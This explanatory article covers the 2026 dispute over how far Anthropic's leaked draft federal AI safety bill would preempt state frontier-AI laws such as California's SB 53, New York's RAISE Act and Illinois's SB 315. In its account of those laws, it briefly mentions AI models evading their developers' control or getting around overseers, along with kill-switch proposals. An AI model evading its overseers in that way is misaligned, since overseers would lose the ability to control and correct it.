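# The dispute over state-law preemption in Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill

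## State AI safety laws and federal preemption before October 2026

In October 2026, a draft of a federal AI safety law became public in the United States. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had written the 37-page text and shown it in confidence to a few congressional offices. The draft dealt with catastrophic risk, which in laws of this kind means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models whose training takes more computation than a threshold in the law. Critics complained that the draft would override safety laws that several states had passed and make a dangerous model harder to stop. The complaint about state law came out of a dispute that had already lasted well over a year.

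### How federal law overrides state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it can override state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), written for members of Congress, describes several kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Field preemption applies where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. Conflict preemption applies where nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

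The AI bills at issue rely on express preemption, so most of the dispute is over the wording of a single clause. But courts may still look for field or conflict preemption in a statute that has an express clause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains.

How much authority a state loses depends on whether the federal standard is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress gives AI developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a state legislature wants reports within 24. The state can pass its 24-hour law if the federal deadline is a floor, but under a ceiling that law has no force and developers can take the full 72 hours. Because a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 24 hours, the state's law would normally be preempted only if Congress chose a ceiling.

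Congress can soften preemption with a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. In the example, Congress might impose the 72-hour ceiling and still save every state law on fraud or child protection. The effect of such a clause depends heavily on its exact wording (Duke University guide, 2022). AI bills often save "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. According to a commentary in Just Security, drafters presumably borrowed the phrase from constitutional doctrines with other purposes, such as protecting religious practice, and courts may read it in ways legislators did not expect.

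### Two failed attempts and a presidential order

States moved ahead of Congress on AI safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that Congress produced many AI bills but enacted little. California passed SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026), New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315. All three laws require the largest developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Other state laws dealt with chatbots and children, biased algorithms or deepfakes.

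In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's budget package. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use. A hostile analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee interpreted "AI system" as covering nearly everything a modern computer does, from facial recognition to financial risk models, and listed "Nothing" as what the moratorium's savings clause would save.

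To make the moratorium more acceptable, senators tied it to states' eligibility for federal broadband money, as the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* recounts, and a compromise between the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz cut it to five years. IAPP reported that Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, called the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the provision that shields online platforms from some liability for what their users post. After the compromise fell through, Blackburn forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

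Opponents of preemption have cited the margin of the Senate's vote against the moratorium ever since, sometimes as evidence for more than it shows. The moratorium would have suspended state laws without giving the public any federal protection in exchange. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes it as replacing them "with essentially nothing". The lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators would vote on a federal safety standard that displaced only state laws on the same subject.

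The idea came back within months. In late November Trump asked Congress to add a provision blocking state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Dozens of state attorneys general, including California's, urged Congress to refuse. So did the signatories of a letter from the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025), who also objected to a presidential order then under consideration. Republicans took the provision out, but Trump's opposition to laws such as the RAISE Act was unlikely to wane, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

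On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Only Congress has the authority to preempt state laws broadly, as Jung (2026), a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, points out, so the order put pressure on states instead. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding conditional on states' compliance. It also told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to recommend a federal statute that would preempt state laws conflicting with the administration's AI policy.

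The Commerce Department was to withhold part of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia separately resisted the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration's push had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

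Republicans proposed different forms of preemption. The law firm Reed Smith reads the order as an attempt at a federal ceiling and contrasts it with a bill from Blackburn that would have set a floor and preempted state AI laws only where they conflicted with it. In March 2026 the White House released its own framework as a template for legislation, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reported. The administration still lacked a bill with Democratic votes behind it.

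### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Bullock attributes her decision to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented capabilities in cyberattack and defense. On 4 June 2026 the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, backed by two more House members from each party.

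The June draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits by licensed outside bodies. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. "Development" covered roughly everything a developer does to a model before releasing it, including choosing the training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Laws of general application, common-law remedies (such as the right to sue for negligence) and laws on the use or deployment of AI would have stayed in force, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

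The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said in a question-and-answer sheet that the bill would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated images, audio and video. It used a softer word, "federalized", for the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

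The June draft would have changed incident reporting much as in the invented example above. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The draft allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and for three years neither state could have enforced its own deadline.

The sponsors argued that protection should not depend on where a person lives. In an op-ed quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, they objected to protections that exist "only in a handful of states" and to making innovators "navigate dozens of different legal regimes". In a statement included in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws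 could cause the country to fall behind China. Under the draft, state attorneys general could have opted in to receive developers' reports and gone to court to enforce the federal rules. The sponsors defended this arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. State legislatures, however, could not have raised the federal standard.

### The objections and the narrower bill of July

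Opponents organized within days. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, told Roll Call that the draft turned the floor in state law "into a federal ceiling". On 16 June ARI (2026) published a letter in which state lawmakers objected that the clause would freeze a wide range of laws just as the technology was changing fastest. More than 200 legislators of both parties from 42 states had signed it, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

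More than 130 organizations signed a blunter letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They conceded that the draft had worthwhile provisions, but saw no reason why Congress should have to ban state regulation to enact them. They called the ban the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping". They urged Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", as quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026).

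Civil-rights groups objected that the draft left out civil rights. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Route Fifty that people would lose jobs, housing and health care because of discriminatory systems, or even be wrongly imprisoned. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI works on safety, liked the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the draft, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

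These critics mostly wanted the preemption removed. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI risk, thought the federal half of the draft was the best yet proposed, but criticized how broadly the preemption clause reached. No existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it. When interpreting comparable language, however, courts have paid more attention to what a state law does than to how legislators labeled it.

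His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. A federal statute barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban was preempted because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots and children might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining the model, even though the law applies to the businesses that operate chatbots and does not mention training. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic bias law and a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried more about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029 as the models grew more capable.

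His list is a forecast about an untested phrase, and the Future of Privacy Forum was less alarmed. Its analysts called the clause far narrower than the 2025 moratorium and expected it to affect mainly the frontier safety laws. But they found the same problem. Many state laws do not separate development from deployment, so a rule on how a company offers a chatbot can also govern how it trains one. Their agreement on this point makes the objection hard to dismiss as campaigning. Bullock proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects, and leave all other state rules alone.

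The sponsors largely adopted this approach. On 23 July 2026 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with a preemption clause that no longer depends on the term "development". According to the text in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the clause covers the three subjects on Bullock's list, and the savings clause now expressly preserves state laws protecting minors from AI harms. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the more targeted bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

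The bill therefore substantively addressed the objection about breadth but not the demand for a floor. The federal standard remained a ceiling on the three subjects, and the three-year limit was gone. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson acknowledged the improvement but objected that the bill would permanently restrict the states. He also objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the private market for outside assessment would take years to set up, and he feared that loose drafting could still preempt laws protecting patients and consumers.

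Anthropic was on record that summer as wanting any preemption clause "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Jung, writing in June, took this as a sign that even the private sector was becoming less supportive of preemption.

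## What the draft bill said about state law

When Anthropic asked for a narrow preemption clause in the summer of 2026, it was campaigning for a policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, rather than a bill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework as a plan for how governments should handle catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, including a legal power to block dangerous deployments. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says federal policymakers wanted to know how the proposal would look as a bill. Anthropic therefore put it into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's statement at length and disputes much of it.

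### An unfinished document

Politico made the draft bill public on Friday, 16 October 2026. Three days later Luis Alberto Montezuma, who writes about privacy policy, attached all 37 pages to a LinkedIn post. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) described the document from that post. Rijo had not seen Politico's report and treated the draft as unverified. He was cautious about its origin because the word "Anthropic" appears nowhere in the document.

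Anthropic has confirmed that the draft bill is its own. A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino called it "the legislative language we suggested for discussion". He also said that "a version" had reached the press, so other versions may exist.

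The text was far from ready for a vote. A header on every page labeled it a discussion draft, privileged and confidential, and attorney work product, and a note dated the last edit to 29 September 2026. It had no sponsor, bill number or committee. The findings section, where Congress usually explains why it is legislating, was empty. The omission matters for preemption because findings are one source courts use to determine how far Congress intended a federal statute to displace state law.

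The drafters had not chosen a title. The bracketed options were the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act of 2026, and "TBD". The draft refers to the regulator throughout by the bracketed placeholder "Enforcement Authority", although the definitions give that role to the Department of Commerce. Penalty amounts, time limits and an appropriation figure are in brackets or blank, as Rijo notes. States would have given up rules they could enforce in exchange for federal ones, but that exchange is hard to judge because nobody outside Anthropic could tell what a company would have paid for breaking the federal rules.

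### The companies it covered

The draft bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and feedback) or other "material modification." If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the original run and later uses 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model qualifies. The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained such a model or started to.

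California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the draft's 10^25. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls below California's threshold but would have been a frontier model under the draft. The June framework also used 10^25, according to Quartz (2026).

The draft also had a revenue test, which Rijo gives as $500 million. The framework's version applied to developers that had passed 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026). Huxiu, a Chinese business site, counted five companies that met both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This estimate may be low, since the draft's reference to foreign commerce could bring in Chinese developers with American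 customers.

The draft used compute and revenue to define frontier developers and, within that group, large frontier developers. The main duties appear to have fallen on the large ones, judging from summaries of the draft rather than its operative wording. In Rijo's summary, "the biggest AI labs" would have had to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside experts to check their models, with a new assessment every 180 days. A federal court could have suspended a model that threatened mass harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, harshly criticized the draft as a whole but praised its provisions on companies' security and its coverage of failures to contain a model and the risks of automating AI research.

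If the summaries are right, the bill's compute threshold was a tenth of California's but would have widened coverage less than that difference suggests. Companies that earn half a billion dollars a year from frontier models tend to train very large ones, and most of them were probably above California's threshold already. The lower threshold would have mattered mainly for a high-revenue company with a mid-sized model.

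### The three subjects closed to states

In return for the federal duties, the draft would have barred states from making their own rules for AI developers on three subjects. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, and Rijo gives nearly the same list. The following account of the clause relies on such reports and on Cimino's description, not on the exact statutory wording, and several questions about the clause depend on that wording.

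On these subjects, states could not have set stricter requirements than the federal standard. For example, a state could not have required outside evaluators to examine models every 90 days instead of every 180.

The list closely resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim judged that the draft bill handled preemption much as the House bill does, preempting state laws written to govern "frontier AI", such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while leaving child-safety laws and some others in place. He identified one addition, which would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Apart from that addition, if the wording is as close as he reports, someone who accepts the reach of the FRONTIER Act's clause would have trouble rejecting Anthropic's as too broad and would have to object instead to what states got in exchange.

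Anthropic's drafters also seem to have avoided the phrase that caused so much difficulty in June. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, with a list of exceptions that, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* notes, included whatever authority the act itself gave to states. Because that clause is defined by an activity, it can cover any state law that affects how companies build models, whatever the law is for. A clause defined by subjects covers only laws on those subjects. For example, a state might forbid companies to train companion chatbots to discourage teenagers from logging off. The June draft would have put that law at risk because it plainly regulates development, but a clause limited to disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation would not have affected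 it.

### The words that set its reach

Published descriptions of the first subject in the clause differ. Stanciuc calls it "public disclosure", Rijo calls it "safety disclosure", and Cimino, explaining where Anthropic thought national standards made sense, wrote of "public disclosure of testing". These may all be loose paraphrases of the same statutory phrase, but the wording would have affected whether the draft overrode laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data. If the subject was "public disclosure", the draft would have overridden that law, at least for the companies the clause covered. If it was "public disclosure of testing", the law would have survived, because the summaries do not disclose testing. If it was "safety disclosure", the outcome would have depended on whether a court thought a summary of training data was about safety.

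Limiting preemption to catastrophic risk, as Bullock's "one-to-one" proposal did, would have removed much of this uncertainty. Without that limit, "third-party evaluation" could include an audit of whether a model treats job applicants fairly, and the state would have to rely on the savings clause to protect its law.

The clause's reach also depends on which companies it protects from state rules. A startup with $100 million in revenue whose largest model needed 3 × 10^25 operations would have been a frontier developer, but it would have fallen below the revenue line and, according to the published summaries, been exempt from the main federal duties. If the clause displaced state rules for every frontier developer, no state could have made the startup report incidents, and the main federal reporting duty would not have applied to it either. That would have repeated, on a small scale, the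 main defect of the 2025 moratorium, which removed state rules without replacing them. If the clause displaced state rules only for developers above the revenue line, it would not have stopped states from regulating the startup. Rijo describes the preempted rules as rules on "AI developers", which is broader than either reading.

### What states would have kept

The draft bill left a good deal of state law in force. Rijo lists laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. Stanciuc mentions civil-rights laws, which the June draft had omitted, angering civil-rights groups. Cimino adds whistleblower laws and "the role of state common law on liability".

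Common law is the body of rules judges have built up through their decisions. Preserving it matters because courts sometimes treat a lawsuit as a form of state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a balloon catheter that had burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices, and the Supreme Court held that a negligence claim would impose such a requirement, so the suit failed. Cimino cited federal rules for high-risk medical devices as an example of ordinary preemption. An AI statute that copied those rules without preserving the common law could have shielded developers from lawsuits by people their models had injured. According to Cimino, those people could still have sued under the draft bill, and the high threshold for catastrophic risk would not have absolved companies of liability.

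However, lawsuits for damages mostly come after the harm. The threat of being sued can make a developer more careful in advance, but lawsuits do not give a state the information it would have received from disclosure and incident reports.

The draft would have preempted parts of some state laws and left other parts in force. If a frontier safety law required incident reports in one section and protected whistleblowers in another, the draft would have displaced only the first section. It is harder to apply the draft to a single requirement that falls under both the preemption clause and the savings clause. For example, a state might order chatbot companies to test whether their models encourage self-harm in minors and to publish the results. The order protects children, which the savings clause allows, but it also compels public disclosure about safety, which the preemption clause forbids.

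Drafters can settle such conflicts in a few words. A savings clause that begins "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act" takes priority over the preemption clause. If it saves state laws only "except as provided" in the preemption clause, the preemption clause takes priority, and the list of saved subjects may protect very little of what that clause covers. Cimino says only that the language "allows states to address" these matters, which is compatible with either wording.

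### The rule on ambiguity

The draft bill also protected state law in close cases. "Where there is ambiguity, the language favors state powers," Cimino wrote. Anthropic had asked for this in the summer. Under such a rule, when a preemption clause has two reasonable readings, judges must choose the one that leaves the state law in force.

Without a written rule, courts would not necessarily resolve doubts in the states' favor. They have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas states traditionally govern. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said it would not apply that presumption where a statute contains an express preemption clause, and would look to the plain wording instead. The draft bill relied on an express clause, so a written rule favoring the states could have changed results. Under such a rule, a judge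 who could not decide whether AB 2013 concerned safety, or whether the order about self-harm tests was mainly a disclosure rule, would have had to uphold the state's law.

The rule favoring state powers applies only when a judge finds the text ambiguous, and judges often disagree about whether a text is ambiguous. It would not have protected the core of the state frontier laws, because a requirement that a frontier developer publish its safety plan is a disclosure rule on any reading, which leaves no ambiguity to resolve in the states' favor.

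Cimino's list of planned corrections shows two places where the protection fell short. He wanted to make it clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. If states may not make rules on third-party evaluation, a requirement that evaluators hold a state license would seem to be barred too, and a court might well find the bill unambiguous on that point.

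Shutdown capacity is harder to explain, because a law requiring a developer to be able to turn its model off does not, on its face, involve disclosure, reporting or evaluation. A clause confined to those subjects should not have affected such a law. Either the clause was broader than reports of it suggest, or Anthropic worried that courts would apply the separate bar on states suspending a model to laws that only required an off switch. Stanciuc reported that Cimino conceded the preemption language was "not precise enough".

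## Which state laws were at stake

When Anthropic's draft became public in October 2026, three states had laws aimed specifically at frontier models, and only California's was in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Massachusetts was considering a stricter bill, and California's governor had ordered a study of stricter measures. The draft's preemption clause was imprecise, but it plainly covered much of what these laws and proposals would do.

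### SB 53 in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the bill record of Cal OES, California's emergency services office. The California Legislature's *Senate Bil No. 53* (2025) sorts companies into frontier developers and large frontier developers, as the draft bill does, but its threshold of 10^26 operations is higher. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. All revenue counts, so Google would meet the revenue test through advertising alone.

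Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

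The framework must address ten topics, including the capabilities that would make the developer treat a model as dangerous, the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

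Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies only have to list basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

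SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and precautions, and the state can penalize a developer for ignoring them or misleading the public about them. California had set no standard for how safe a model must be, so the draft bill could not have preempted one. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but a company that uses them very little can apparently say so. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

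A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The first annual state report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Members of Congress who read Anthropic's draft in the autumn therefore had no annual figures on incidents reported under the only working state system.

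SB 53 also protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It has its own preemption clause, which overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so California had accepted the case for a single rule at least over its own local governments.

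### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

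The changes brought the act close to SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It also lists the same ten framework topics, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a condition that nearly all commercial chatbots meet. Like California, New York requires no outside audit.

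New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. The clock starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the department has broad powers to write rules under the act, so New York could add detail without new legislation.

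New York also has something close to a registration system. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company, its contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's operating costs.

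The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but would not face these fines for failing to do so.

### SB 315 in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The heaviest duties again fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the public gets transparency reports on new frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

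The 72-hour incident reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, a summary from before the signing. Developers must also notify law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that the maximum penalties match New York's.

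The disclosure requirement and whistleblower duties in Illinois's frontier AI safety law start on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Congress had enacted Anthropic's draft during 2027 with immediate preemption, the Illinois audit requirement would never have taken effect.

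*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the auditor's job as checking whether a company complies with its own standards. An auditor could therefore catch a developer that promised to test whether its model could help with biological weapons and skipped the test, but not one that never promised it. The assessments in Anthropic's draft would have taken place every 180 days, about twice as often as the audits, and Hashim says the evaluators would have assessed both models and company practices for catastrophic risk. In frequency and subject alone, this would have gone further than anything a state had enacted. That comparison leaves out how good the evaluators would have been, which drew much of the criticism.

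Law firms that advise developers disagree on whether the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say Illinois has added to a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they already work as a national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise finds the three very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit requirement. The texts of the California and New York laws support the view that they are harmonized. A company that writes one detailed framework and reports safety incidents within 72 hours will satisfy most of both laws, and the rest is largely extra filing.

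### The stricter measures on the way

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put frontier AI rules into an economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (2026). Senators passed the bill, which also authorized $575.4 million in borrowing, just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

An amendment to the bill went well beyond the other states' laws. Its text as filed, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, would require a large developer to engage an outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and to have an independent evaluation at least once every 120 days. Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*, which contains the Senate's summary of what it passed, also gives a four-month interval and lists separate audits of whether developers comply with the new rules. The evaluator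 would examine each type of catastrophic risk that the developer's models pose, and the models' ability to automate AI research. This would be an assessment of whether the models are dangerous, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its word. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described the plan as the most stringent set of state safeguards in the country.

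The Massachusetts proposal may fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House passed its own version of the economic development bill on 8 July, by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that both chambers appointed negotiators on 30 July and were still negotiating on 3 December. The House's chief budget writer said legislators might not finish all twelve of the bills then in negotiation. If the chambers have not agreed on a text when the session ends on 5 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

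California Governor Gavin Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 in September 2026. It told state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models by 16 November, and to work out how independent verification bodies could operate inside AI labs, according to Mills (2026) in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*. The order did not itself require a shutoff, CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

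The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after the deadline. A panel of four experts drew them up after several high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the panel wanted state officials to be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. The panel also proposed expanding incident reports, cutting California's 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, and letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI.

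The panel recommended that California license outside auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. California already had a law creating a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) and another setting standards for them (SB 813), and Newsom had sped up the implementation of both.

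None of the panel's proposals is law. Legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, said he would move quickly to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". At the time of the leak, the strictest state rules under consideration were in one provision of a stalled Massachusetts bill and in an unfinished report. Anthropic's draft would have blocked much of both. For a critic who expected frontier models to become much more dangerous, losing those rules would probably have been worse than losing SB 53.

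### The laws that would have stayed

Most state AI law does not address catastrophic risk. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) mentions state activity on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California Governor Newsom acted on more than a dozen AI bills besides SB 53 in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In September 2026 he signed dozens more, including protections for children, workers and people who live near data centers.

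Opponents of preemption tended to defend all of these state laws together. When President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, the California Governor's Office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) listed the state's frontier law alongside its protections against self-harm and sexually explicit deepfakes, and warned of risks to children and seniors. Anthropic's draft was much narrower than some critics implied when they spoke as if it put every state protection at risk.

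SB 243, which California passed in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at intervals that they are talking to a machine. The draft kept child-safety and consumer rules like these. Companies must also publish the protocol, and this small requirement is the only part in doubt, because a lawyer could try to call it a safety disclosure if the company is a frontier developer.

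The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete personal information that businesses hold about them. It applies to AI companies as well as shops, but the draft bill exempted privacy laws from preemption.

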